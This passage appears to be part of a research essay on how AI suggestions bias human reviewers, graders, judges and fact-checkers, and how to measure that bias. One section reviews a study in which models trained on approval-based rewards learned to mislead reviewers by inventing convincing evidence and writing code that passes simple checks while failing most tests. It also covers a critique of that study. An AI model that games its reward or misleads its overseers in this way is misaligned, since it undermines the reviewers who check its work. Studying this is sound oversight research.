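Schroeder and colleagues measured the size of this effect using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against the labels chosen by the majority of people working unaided. Each scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen that model's suggestions. On the label for trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. The models' labels were the same in both comparisons, so the scores differed only because the human labels did.

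The example of 100 outputs shows how such a key distorts later checks. The AI is right 80% of the time, but if the team counts every accepted output as right, the unaided reviewers' decisions put its accuracy at 68% and the aided reviewers' decisions put it at 85%. The more reviewers defer to the AI, the more accurate it appears, and if they accepted every output, its measured accuracy would be 100%.

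Suppose the team saves the 85 accepted outputs as reference answers, 13 of which are wrong. The old model would score 100%. A new model that answered every item correctly would match only 72 of the reference answers and score 85%, so the team might reject a better model. If the team used the same items to test reviewers, it would mark people down for spotting the 13 mistakes. If it used them for training, the new model would learn the old one's errors.

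Reviewers who copy the same AI suggestion will agree whether or not it is right. High agreement therefore doesn't show that labels are reliable, although many teams treat it as a sign that they are. All five of Schroeder and colleagues' annotators chose GPT-4's label 38% of the time when the form highlighted it, compared with 8% when they were unaided. It is safer to record which labels came from aided reviewers and to evaluate models only on labels from reviewers who didn't see the AI's output.

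### Four policy experts

Crowdworkers may be easier to sway than specialists, especially on a topic they have no stake in. In an earlier experiment, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024, *The LLM Effect*) tested four experts in international policy. Each expert assigned topics to the paragraphs of two interview transcripts, with GPT-4's suggestions for one and without them for the other. The interviews were about AI policy in India and lasted about an hour each.

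The researchers measured agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0% if agreement is no better than chance and 100% if it is perfect. The average kappa rose from 43.9% without suggestions to 71.5% with them.

| Expert | Agreement with GPT-4, unaided | Agreement with GPT-4, aided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 70.7% |
| 3 | 59.6% | 62.2% |
| 4 | 29.0% | 84.4% |

Choi and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, but their test treats every paragraph as independent, and paragraphs labelled by the same person aren't. Comparing the two columns for the four experts gives a p-value of about 0.09. The result fits what Schroeder and colleagues later found in a much larger sample, but on its own it is only suggestive, and the size of the effect for a typical expert is very uncertain.

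Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts worked much faster with suggestions, averaging 225 words per minute instead of 96, excluding the fourth expert, who was interrupted. The third expert worked nearly four times as fast with suggestions but agreed with the model barely more often. So a reviewer who speeds up isn't necessarily copying the AI, although one person's results can't establish much.

In an earlier stage of the study, the experts had drawn up the list of topics. Two started from a list of 22 that GPT-4 had generated, mostly merged or deleted its topics instead of adding their own, and ended up with 12. The two who started from nothing ended up with 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20. Five of those topics, including policing and surveillance, were entirely absent from GPT-4's list. Blinded reviewers can be particularly useful for finding such omissions, because an aided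 reviewer who checks every item on the AI's list may not think about what isn't on it.

### A court that hid the recommendation in half its cases

The best field evidence comes from a trial at a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe it as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. At a hearing soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and the court turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the assessment for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even.

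Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year and found that the recommendation had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) includes counts from the same trial that show patterns that are not visible in the overall figure.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
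| Judge required cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge required cash bail when the formula recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge required cash bail when the formula recommended release | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge became harsher when the formula recommended cash bail and more lenient when it recommended release, and the two changes cancelled out. A team that compared only overall acceptance rates would have missed the influence. A blinded parallel review therefore has to compare decisions separately for each of the AI's verdicts, so the team has to store the verdicts it hides from reviewers.

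The judge's agreement with the recommendation rose by 5.6 percentage points, far less than the changes in the labelling experiments. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, likewise concludes that such tools have so far had only modest effects, if any, on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges may be harder to influence because they take public responsibility for their decisions and have other information, which in Dane County included a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. But a formula that prints a recommendation is also much less persuasive than a chatbot that can argue for one.

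### Measuring errors when only accepted items get a follow-up

To measure whether the judge's decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with missing outcomes. When the judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released on a promise. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Review teams have the same problem, because they learn that they accepted faulty code when it breaks but rarely learn whether code they rejected would have worked.

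Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment gets around part of the problem. It can't reveal either group's error rate, but it does reveal the difference between them. For a review team, with each quantity as a share of all items:

change in error rate = change in bad outputs accepted − change in good outputs accepted

Both quantities concern only accepted outputs. The formula works because random assignment gives the groups about the same share of good outputs, so each extra good output that a group accepts is one fewer that it wrongly rejects. In the 100-output example, the arguments led reviewers to accept 5 more bad outputs and 12 more good ones, so the error rate fell by 7 points. The formula assumes that the AI's verdict affects later events only through the reviewer's decision. That would be false if, say, engineers monitored code more closely when the AI had flagged it.

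In the court trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues used a version that adjusts for the details of each case and found no significant change in the judge's error rate. They also estimated that following the formula in every case would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than leaving the decisions to the judge.

Detecting influence takes far less data than detecting the errors it causes, so Imai and colleagues' counts can't show that the influence was harmless. By the simple formula, the error rate was about 2 points lower for new crimes and about 1 point higher for missed court dates when the judge saw the recommendation, but the margin of error is around 7 points in each case. If the recommendation changed only the 5.6% of decisions that make up the rise in agreement, all of those changes could have been mistakes without producing a clear result.

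### Habits that carry over between items

The same judge handled the cases with and without the recommendation, so experience with one kind of case could have affected decisions in the other. Imai and colleagues tested whether the share of cases with a recommendation on one court day predicted the judge's decisions on the next court day. They found no evidence that it did (p = 0.71), but they warn that the test could reliably detect only a large effect.

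Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that the test would have missed the most likely kind of carry-over however many cases it included. The test shuffles which earlier cases had a recommendation, but the judge still sees recommendations in about half of all cases. If the judge's habits depend on that overall share, shuffling doesn't change them, so the test can't detect the carry-over.

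Their main example is a judge who takes recommendations more seriously the more often they appear, as in Wang and Baiocchi's model of automation bias. Suppose that when the judge disagrees with a recommendation, the chance of following it anyway is 20% plus 0.4 times the share of past cases that had one. With recommendations in half the cases, the chance settles at 40%, and with recommendations in every case it is 60%. If always following the formula would raise the use of cash bail by 10 points, a trial that alternates would find an effect of 4 points, while the effect in full use would be 6. In general:

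shortfall = a × ρ / 2

Here a is how strongly exposure affects the judge (0.4 in the example), and ρ is how much the decisions would change if the judge always followed the recommendation (10 points).

Carry-over can also bias the result in the other direction. A judge who can act on only a limited number of warnings may respond to a smaller share of them as they become more frequent, and an alternating trial would then overestimate the effect of full use. If the judge learns of the formula's mistakes and loses trust in it, the result will depend on how often the formula was wrong during the trial.

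Raji and Liu tested these ideas by giving the real Dane County cases to simulated judges. Changing how the cases with recommendations were spread among the judges changed the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white female defendants but hardly at all for white men. Raji and Liu programmed the habits into the judges, so the simulation shows how large the distortion could be but is not evidence that the real judge had any such habit.

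Carry-over can affect the unaided items too. Raji and Liu point out that a judge who sees some scores may infer patterns and apply them where the score is hidden. This would be easy with a formula that uses only age and criminal history. The judge's decisions without the score would then partly reflect the formula, and the comparison would understate the formula's influence.

In Choi and colleagues' study, all four experts had already worked with GPT-4's suggestions before they labelled their unaided transcript, two in the stage that produced the topic list and two on their aided transcript. If they had picked up the model's way of applying topics, their unaided labels would have matched the model's more than they would have without that exposure, and the study would have underestimated the effect of the suggestions.

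The remedy is to assign reviewers, not items, to the aided and blinded conditions, as Schroeder and colleagues did. Wang and Baiocchi suggest this design for trials with few reviewers because it estimates the total effect more efficiently than their staggered schedule. However, it can't separate the habituation and skilling effects. With very few reviewers, one unusually strict person can also produce a difference between the groups. Comparing both groups' decisions from before the AI was introduced helps to correct for that.

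Even this design can miss a lasting shift if the blinded reviewers have worked with the AI before. Suppose that a year of reading its arguments has taught the whole team to accept weaker evidence. Hiding the arguments from half of them won't restore their old standards, so both groups may make the same decisions, and the AI will appear to have no influence. Detecting the change requires a blinded group of people who have never worked with the AI, and they may take months to become as good at the job as the reviewers they are checking.

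## Graders shown an AI's score or explanation

Marking is a useful test of reviewers because a rubric can set the fair mark in advance. Experimenters can then randomly vary the suggested mark and its supposed source, and measure how much error a bad suggestion leaves in the grader's final mark. The labelling and court studies lacked a full set of right answers, so they measured influence better than harm.

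This works only if the rubric leaves little room for interpretation. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that human markers of physics essays agreed very poorly with one another. An AI could match the average and spread of their marks without being able to tell good essays from bad ones.

### A mark that was wrong on purpose

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise each, usually in their own subject. A list stated which of the student's five answers were right, so working out the fair mark took only counting. The exercise came with a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed to a colleague for about half the teachers and to an AI for the rest. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8,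 so the 5 was too harsh. Others saw one with a single right answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured the error that remained:

remaining error = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

| | Labelled as a colleague's mark | Labelled as an AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
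| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label (confidence interval about 7% to 36%), after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%.

When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between the two cases in a model that combines them. However, comparing the two separate estimates as if they were independent gives a p-value of about 0.15, so the evidence that the direction of the error matters is weaker than the evidence that the AI label protected harsh marks.

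### What the label isolates

The checklist determined the right mark, so who had suggested the 5 had no bearing on it. The extra 0.30 points are an improper shift by the cause test. They are also improper by the truth test, because they moved teachers further from the right mark.

But the label accounts for only a small part of the error. As a rough simplification, the error has three parts:

remaining error = the grader's own habits + the pull of any suggested mark + the effect of the AI label

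Random assignment makes the first two parts equal on average under both labels, so subtracting one group's error from the other's removes them and leaves the effect of believing that an AI gave the mark. This difference doesn't include anchoring on the mark itself, which can happen whoever gave it. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh 5 still ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark, nearly half of the three-point distance between the two. If teachers treated an AI's mark exactly as they treat a colleague's, their error would fall by about 0.3 points, from 1.7 to 1.4.

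We can't tell how much of the 1.39 is due to anchoring, because some teachers may think that four right answers out of five deserve a 7. Measuring the effect would require another group of teachers who grade the same exercise without a suggested mark.

The missing group also makes it hard to compare harsh marks with lenient ones. The researchers kept the suggested mark at 5 and changed the student's work, so the harsh mark always went with a good exercise and the lenient one with a poor exercise. Teachers may dislike giving anyone a 2, which would explain why errors were larger in the lenient case under both labels. Suggesting a 5 to some teachers and a 9 to others for the same exercise, one that deserves a 7, would avoid this.

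The task was also much easier than real marking because the right answers were already ticked. Goulas and colleagues point out that ambiguity, fatigue and time pressure could make teachers rely on an AI more or judge more independently.

### Why harsh marks might survive

Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." In the researchers' analysis, the teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for 73% of the label's effect, and their ratings of its responsibility account for 47%. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so they can't be separate causes.

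The article also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it more competent. They gave the ratings after marking the exercise, so some may have used them to justify a mark they had already entered.

The label's effect on harsh marks was statistically significant among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but not among teachers outside each of those groups. Monash Business School calls this one of the study's most striking findings. The pattern is weak evidence that these groups are more deferential, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the true effects are the same. Goulas and colleagues advise caution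 because some of the confidence intervals overlap.

If teachers do let harsh AI marks through more readily, the harm depends on how often AI graders are too harsh. Several have been more generous than people. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent gave handwritten university exams an average of 0.68 marks more than the human grader, although the two sets of marks were almost perfectly correlated. In *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), the AI also generally awarded more points than the human examiners. But on the physics essays, where human markers agreed poorly, the AI's marks averaged about 14 points lower than the human marks. A school would need to know whether its own AI tends to be harsh or generous before deciding which marks to check most carefully.

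### Evaluators who graded before they saw the AI's grade

The teachers in Goulas and colleagues' study saw the suggested mark before giving their own. In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) also recorded the grade evaluators gave before seeing the AI's output, and the grades had real consequences. They worked with a non-profit in Ghana that recruits graduates to teach in rural schools. Applicants write six short essays, and evaluators grade each from 1 to 5 against a detailed rubric.

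The experiment covered 697 applications, and evaluators had GPT-4's help with 328 of them. They graded an answer, saw GPT-4's grade, and then entered a final grade. For a random half of these applications, they also saw a written rationale for GPT-4's grade.

GPT-4 graded more generously than the evaluators, averaging 3.7 against their 3.0. Its grade matched the evaluator's first grade on 36% of answers, and seeing it raised the match to 48%. When the first grade differed from GPT-4's, evaluators revised theirs 28.5% of the time, but their final grade still differed from GPT-4's 80.6% of the time. On average, they closed about 0.3 points of a 1.4-point gap, a weight of advice of roughly 0.2. This is much less than the near-equal weight the pathologists gave their AI.

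Second thoughts probably explain few of the revisions. Evaluators changed their first grade in only ten of the cases where GPT-4 agreed with it, although that agreement may have discouraged them from reconsidering.

The AI had some influence on the first grades too. Evaluators knew from the start of each application whether GPT-4 would help, and when it would, they spent 10–14% less time on an answer before giving their first grade. Their first grades still matched GPT-4's about as often as unaided evaluators' grades did, so the shorter time did no obvious harm. But a team that records first judgments should check how long reviewers spend on them, because a reviewer who expects help may enter a hasty placeholder, and any later move away from it will look like the AI's influence.

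Evaluators were much more willing to lower their grades than to raise them. They overrode GPT-4 in 87% of cases when its grade was higher than theirs, but in only 45% when it was lower. This resembles the Greek teachers' tolerance of harsh AI marks, but it could also be a reasonable response to GPT-4's generosity, if evaluators had noticed it. GPT-4 usually gave about 0.7 points more than they did, so a GPT-4 grade one point above theirs was little reason to think they had been too strict. A grade below theirs was unusual, and a good reason to suspect that they had been too generous.

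### When resistance is the mistake

Graders in Ghana overrode an AI four times out of five, and the organisation may have lost good recruits as a result, although overriding an AI that often can look like healthy independence. Awuah and colleagues randomly assigned each application to one of three ways of deciding who advanced to a day of interviews and exercises. The assessors on that day had not graded the essays and didn't know how each candidate had been selected.

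| | Evaluators alone | Evaluators with GPT-4's help | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 194 | 328 | 175 |
| Advanced to the interview day | 59% | 66% | 93% |
| Received a job offer | 21% | 25% | 39% |
| Accepted the offer | 15% | 16% | 26% |

GPT-4 advanced nearly everyone and the organisation hadn't filled its places by rank, which partly explains the last column. Among people who came to the interview day, those GPT-4 had advanced were not significantly more likely to get an offer than the others.

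A fairer test compares the 50 candidates ranked highest by the evaluators with the 50 ranked highest by GPT-4. Of the evaluators' top 50, 32% received an offer, and the rate was 17 percentage points higher for GPT-4's top 50. This suggests that GPT-4 also ranked candidates better. The evidence isn't conclusive, because when both sets of grades were used in one model to predict interview scores, their contributions didn't differ significantly.

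The evaluators also followed GPT-4 less as they went on. When they initially disagreed with its grade on an essay written without AI, they overrode it 71% of the time in the first third of the applications they reviewed and about 83% of the time in the last third. They had little chance to learn whether this was wise, because interviews normally take place about a month after applications close.

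Awuah and colleagues suggest that the evaluators lost trust because GPT-4 didn't mark down AI-written essays, which a detection program estimated at about 45% of the answers. Evaluators did override GPT-4 more often on those essays. But where they had initially disagreed with GPT-4, overrides rose about as much for human-written essays, so something else was probably also involved.

It's hard to call any single override a mistake. The rubric didn't tell evaluators to penalise AI-written essays, so those who did departed from it, but an evaluator might reasonably doubt that a polished AI essay reveals much about its author. When two evaluators independently graded the same answer, they agreed only 44% of the time, so there was no clearly correct grade to compare an override with. The case for under-reliance is based on who later received job offers, which is the outcome the organisation cared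 about but not what the rubric measured.

### What a written rationale adds

In the Ghana study, the rationale explained why GPT-4 had chosen its grade rather than the one above or below. Evaluators who saw the rationale tended to follow GPT-4 more often, but only on essays that applicants had written themselves. Awuah and colleagues speculate that on AI-written essays, the rationale made it obvious that GPT-4's grade did not account for who wrote them, so evaluators disregarded it.

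The Ghana trial couldn't establish whether GPT-4's grade for each answer was right. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor's praise was effective, which under the guidelines meant praising a student's effort instead of their ability. Each item had an agreed answer, because two experienced tutors had labelled them all and a learning scientist had settled their disagreements.

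Each participant judged 20 items under each of five displays. One display had no AI output, and the other four showed GPT-4's verdict alone, with written reasoning, with key phrases highlighted, or with both. The researchers chose the items so that GPT-4 was wrong on 4 of every 20. The table shows the share of judgments that participants got wrong.

| | Tutors, AI wrong | Tutors, AI right | Non-tutors, AI wrong | Non-tutors, AI right |
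|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 25% | 54% | 22% |
| Verdict only | 66% | 21% | 76% | 13% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65% | 20% | 79% | 10% |
| Verdict and reasoning | 75% | 16% | 80% | 12% |
| Verdict, highlighting and reasoning | 72% | 16% | 84% | 8% |

Chen and colleagues count every error on an item the AI got wrong as over-reliance. By that measure, tutors who saw only the verdict over-relied on the AI for 66% of these items. But tutors without any AI still got 52% of them wrong, because the items GPT-4 gets wrong are hard for people too. Seeing the verdict therefore raised the error rate by 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for non-tutors.

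For tutors, the written reasoning added another 9 points of error on items the AI got wrong and removed 5 points on items it got right. Across both groups, reasoning significantly increased error where the AI was wrong and reduced it where the AI was right, while highlighting had no significant effect on either. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy.

If the tutors' figures held elsewhere, adding reasoning to the verdict would help when the AI was right more than about 64% of the time and hurt below that. An organisation that uses reviewers mainly to catch errors might prefer to show the verdict alone, even with a very accurate AI. Participants spent about 10 to 12 seconds on each item when they saw the reasoning, compared with 6 or 7 when they saw only the verdict, so taking longer did not protect them from being misled.

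The tutors resisted the AI more than the non-tutors did, which made them more accurate when it was wrong and less accurate when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 71%, against 75% for the non-tutors and 80% for the AI. Chen and colleagues describe this as experts under-relying on AI. But the tutors were no more accurate than the non-tutors when both worked alone, so greater skill at the task doesn't seem to justify their resistance. The tutors were also much younger on average (22 against 39), and the study can't separate the effect of training from other differences between the groups.

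### Agreement with judgments already on the screen

Many organisations have only a log of how often reviewers approved the AI's judgments. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, collected such a log in an economics course at the University of Michigan. Eleven teaching assistants marked essays against about 35 rubric items each. When they had AI help, GPT-4o first marked each item as met or missing, and the teaching assistants could flip any judgment they disagreed with. They approved 88.7% of the judgments and changed the rest.

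Assistants could reach an 88.7% approval rate by judging every item carefully and usually agreeing with the AI, or by skimming and changing whatever looked odd. They told interviewers that they judged each item before checking the AI's judgment, but the software didn't prompt them to record their own judgment first.

Information about the AI's accuracy narrows the possibilities a little. An expert independently marked 60 of the essays, making 2,100 judgments, and GPT-4o's scoring matched 84.6% of them. If that rate held for all the essays, GPT-4o was wrong on 15.4% of items. Each item had only two possible judgments, so every change either fixed an error or created one:

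highest possible final accuracy = 84.6% + 11.3% = 95.9%

lowest possible final accuracy = 84.6% − 11.3% = 73.3%

The approval rate is the same in both cases, but the assistants caught nearly three-quarters of the AI's errors in the first, while in the second they caught none and made thousands of correct judgments wrong.

These figures are weak evidence of anchoring. The assistants approved 88.7% of the AI's judgments, but assistants who never made a mistake would have approved only the 84.6% that were right, and mistakes independent of the AI's would have lowered the rate further. The four-point excess might instead come from the small sample of essays, from mistakes by the expert, or from passages that misled both people and the AI.

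Lu and colleagues cite the 88.7% as support for using GPT-4o to score the essays. Because that figure comes from aided reviewers, it isn't independent confirmation, and the expert's marks are much better evidence. The study's main result depends on the choice of scorer. Students revised their essays better when assistants had AI help, according to GPT-4o's scores. The two groups did not differ significantly on a later test, which people marked without knowing which students had received AI-assisted feedback.

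Changes in the approval rate are just as ambiguous. Teaching assistants reversed an average of 4.7 of the AI's judgments per first draft on the course's first assignment and 0.7 on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer rubrics, which they say made the AI more accurate. Growing familiarity with the tool can't explain it, because the assistants swapped conditions between assignments, so those using the AI on the second hadn't used it on the first. The second group could also have reversed fewer judgments because they trusted the AI more.

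The trial's design offers a way to find out, because assistants marked roughly half the essays without AI help and GPT-4o scored those essays too. Researchers could compare how closely the assistants' scores matched GPT-4o's with and without its judgments on the screen. A closer match when the judgments were visible would be evidence of influence. To learn whether that influence was harmful, researchers would also need to know which of GPT-4o's judgments were wrong. Checking them would be slow, since the expert took more than 13 hours to mark 60 essays.

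## Testing reviewers on items whose answers are known

A team can measure whether reviewers agree with the AI more often after reading its argument, but it needs an answer key to tell how many of the extra agreements are mistakes. The simplest measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept. If reviewers are randomly assigned to see the argument or not, the difference in this rate between the two groups is the share of wrong outputs accepted because of the argument. The key has to come from people who never saw the AI's output.

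### Scoring confidence as well as verdicts

The false acceptance rate counts a hesitant acceptance the same as a certain one. If reviewers also state how likely each output is to be right, the team can draw a calibration curve, which plots the share of outputs that were right at each level of stated confidence. When a well-calibrated reviewer gives outputs an 80% chance of being right, about 80% of them are.

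Suppose a reviewer rates 100 outputs, 80 of them right, and then rates a comparable 100 with the AI's arguments on the screen.

| | Stated probability | Outputs | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 50% | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Unaided | 80% | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Unaided | 95% | 40 | 38 (95%) |
| With arguments | 70% | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| With arguments | 95% | 80 | 66 (82.5%) |

Unaided, the reviewer is perfectly calibrated. With the arguments, when they say an output is 95% likely to be correct, the true figure is 82.5%, and the average probability they give to the 20 wrong outputs rises from 67% to 88%. Their Brier score rises from 0.133 to 0.170 (lower is better), which is worse than the 0.160 they would get by answering 80% every time without reading anything.

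The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = variation in the answers + miscalibration − resolution

The variation depends only on the items, and is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 here. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of outputs given that probability that were right. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the overall 80%, so it is high when a reviewer sorts good outputs from bad ones. The arguments raised miscalibration from 0 to 0.0125 and cut resolution from 0.027 to 0.0025. About a third of the damage is overconfidence, which the team could correct by reading this reviewer's "95%" as 82.5%. The rest is lost information, which no adjustment can recover.

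Good calibration doesn't show that a reviewer can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. If 80% of the outputs are correct, a reviewer who gives every output an 80% chance of being correct is well calibrated. Calibration curves also need a lot of data. If a reviewer gives 20 outputs a 70% chance of being correct and 14 of them are, the true share correct at that confidence level could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%.

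### Reviewers before and after a model learned to win approval

Wen and colleagues used answer keys to test whether training a model to win approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Reviewers judged outputs each model produced before and after reinforcement learning.

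For the reading task, the reward came from a second model that predicted human approval. The researchers tried two such models, one built from people's ratings of arguments about similar questions and the other from the general preferences of chatbot users. They had too few human ratings of programs to do the same for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This roughly imitated human approval, since reviewers in a pilot had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

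Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Each task had 250 questions. Reviewers didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and none saw the same question twice. The researchers calculated false acceptance only on questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the result.

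| | Reading, reward from ratings of arguments | Reading, reward from chat preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |

False acceptance rose by 24.1 points in the first reading set-up and by 18.3 points in programming, while the models' correctness barely changed. In the first set-up, reviewers did worse than chance. Approval there rose by only 6 points, which a developer tracking approval would have seen as a modest improvement. The rise was small because reviewers also seem to have accepted fewer of the right answers, so they had become less able to tell right answers from wrong ones as well as more lenient.

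The sample was fairly small, since the researchers drew most of their questions so that half the outputs were right and half wrong, which left about 100 questions that both versions got wrong. If each output received one verdict, the margin of error on each rise is around 13 points. The direction of the change still looks reliable, because 71% to 90% of reviewers, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes with the trained model.

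Reviewers kept up their effort. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer of the obvious errors that reviewers looked for first. One of its programs passed all four tests a reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

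As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on the answer key. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose far less than under the approval-based rewards. This suggests that the approval-based rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the larger rise in false acceptance.

Reviewers also accepted wrong outputs with more confidence after the training. In the reading task, they approved more of the wrong answers at "100% sure", while in programming the increase was mostly at 75%. The payment scheme makes these levels hard to interpret. A programmer earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence and $1 for an incorrect one, against $4 and $2 at 75% confidence. Someone with no idea whether a program worked would have earned $5 on average by claiming certainty and $3 by claiming 75%. The researchers warn against treating the answers as true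 probabilities. Since the pay was the same for both versions of the model, it can't easily explain why confidence in wrong outputs rose after the training. Payment based on the Brier score would have avoided the problem, because it rewards reviewers most for stating what they actually believe.

The researchers tried and failed to detect such outputs with a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations.

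### Whether the training was realistic

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that flaws in the training code produced much of this effect. To build on the experiment, they first reran the reading task with the reward from chat preferences. At first they got the same training result, with the reward rising and accuracy slipping. Then they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

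The code cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to under 500. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage. The model being trained could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so the model could learn little except how to sound right.

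Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could handle the length, and had it reason before it answered. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passage again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. The truncation was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and they did not retrain that model.

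Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real reviewers often can't read everything either. That is true of many reviewers, but the original paper didn't mention the cuts and presented the training as standard practice.

The critique doesn't change the finding that reviewers accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models, or that neither their approval nor their effort revealed this. It is now much less clear, though, that a competent developer's ordinary training would produce such a model. Chandna and colleagues reason that a model has to fool its reward model before it can learn to fool people, which makes their model's 72% accuracy reassuring. But they didn't rerun the human study, and accuracy alone can't rule out that the model became more persuasive on the 28% it gets wrong.

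### Ten screens for the same fact-checking job

Wen and colleagues changed the model and kept the review screen the same. Jain and colleagues did the opposite in their fact-checking study.

The researchers' AI fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence. The answer key was the majority view of three raters specially trained in fact-checking.

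In the first wave, 475 people checked the sentences without help. The researchers then used the raters' majority verdict on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, and the AI's verdict on the rest. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, against 87.7% for the AI alone. They chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the 89.3% figure may be slightly too high.

The second wave tested what to show raters on those 280 difficult sentences. The researchers split the raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no AI help, and the other nine each saw a different display. The table compares the nine groups' accuracy with the unaided group's, which was 71.3% where the AI was right and 61.5% where it was wrong.

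| What raters saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Reasoning but no verdict | Better | No significant harm |
| Verdict only | Better | No significant harm |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | Better (86%) | Worse (about 45%) |
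| All of these plus confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% follows from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Raters who saw quotations, reasoning and verdicts became about 15 points more accurate where the AI was right and about 16 points less accurate where it was wrong. Overall, they were only slightly more accurate than people with no help.

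Showing reviewers quotations without the AI's conclusions was the only display that improved accuracy where the AI was right and showed no sign of reducing it where the AI was wrong. It raised overall accuracy on the difficult sentences from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). With nine displays compared, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance nearly a fifth of the time, so the result needed repeating. The evidence against harm is also fairly weak, because the AI was wrong on only about 110 of the sentences. Judging by the standard errors for the other displays, a loss of five or six percentage points in accuracy on those sentences would be compatible with the data.

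The line between harmful and harmless displays is also blurry. The verdict with confidence was labeled harmful, with an effect of −0.356 in log-odds, but one of the displays not labeled harmful had an effect of −0.343. It would therefore be unwise to conclude that a bare verdict is safe and that adding a confidence score makes it dangerous.

The debate display seems to have had little influence. It contained twice as much text as any other, and the AI had not been trained to argue both sides, so raters may have skipped it.

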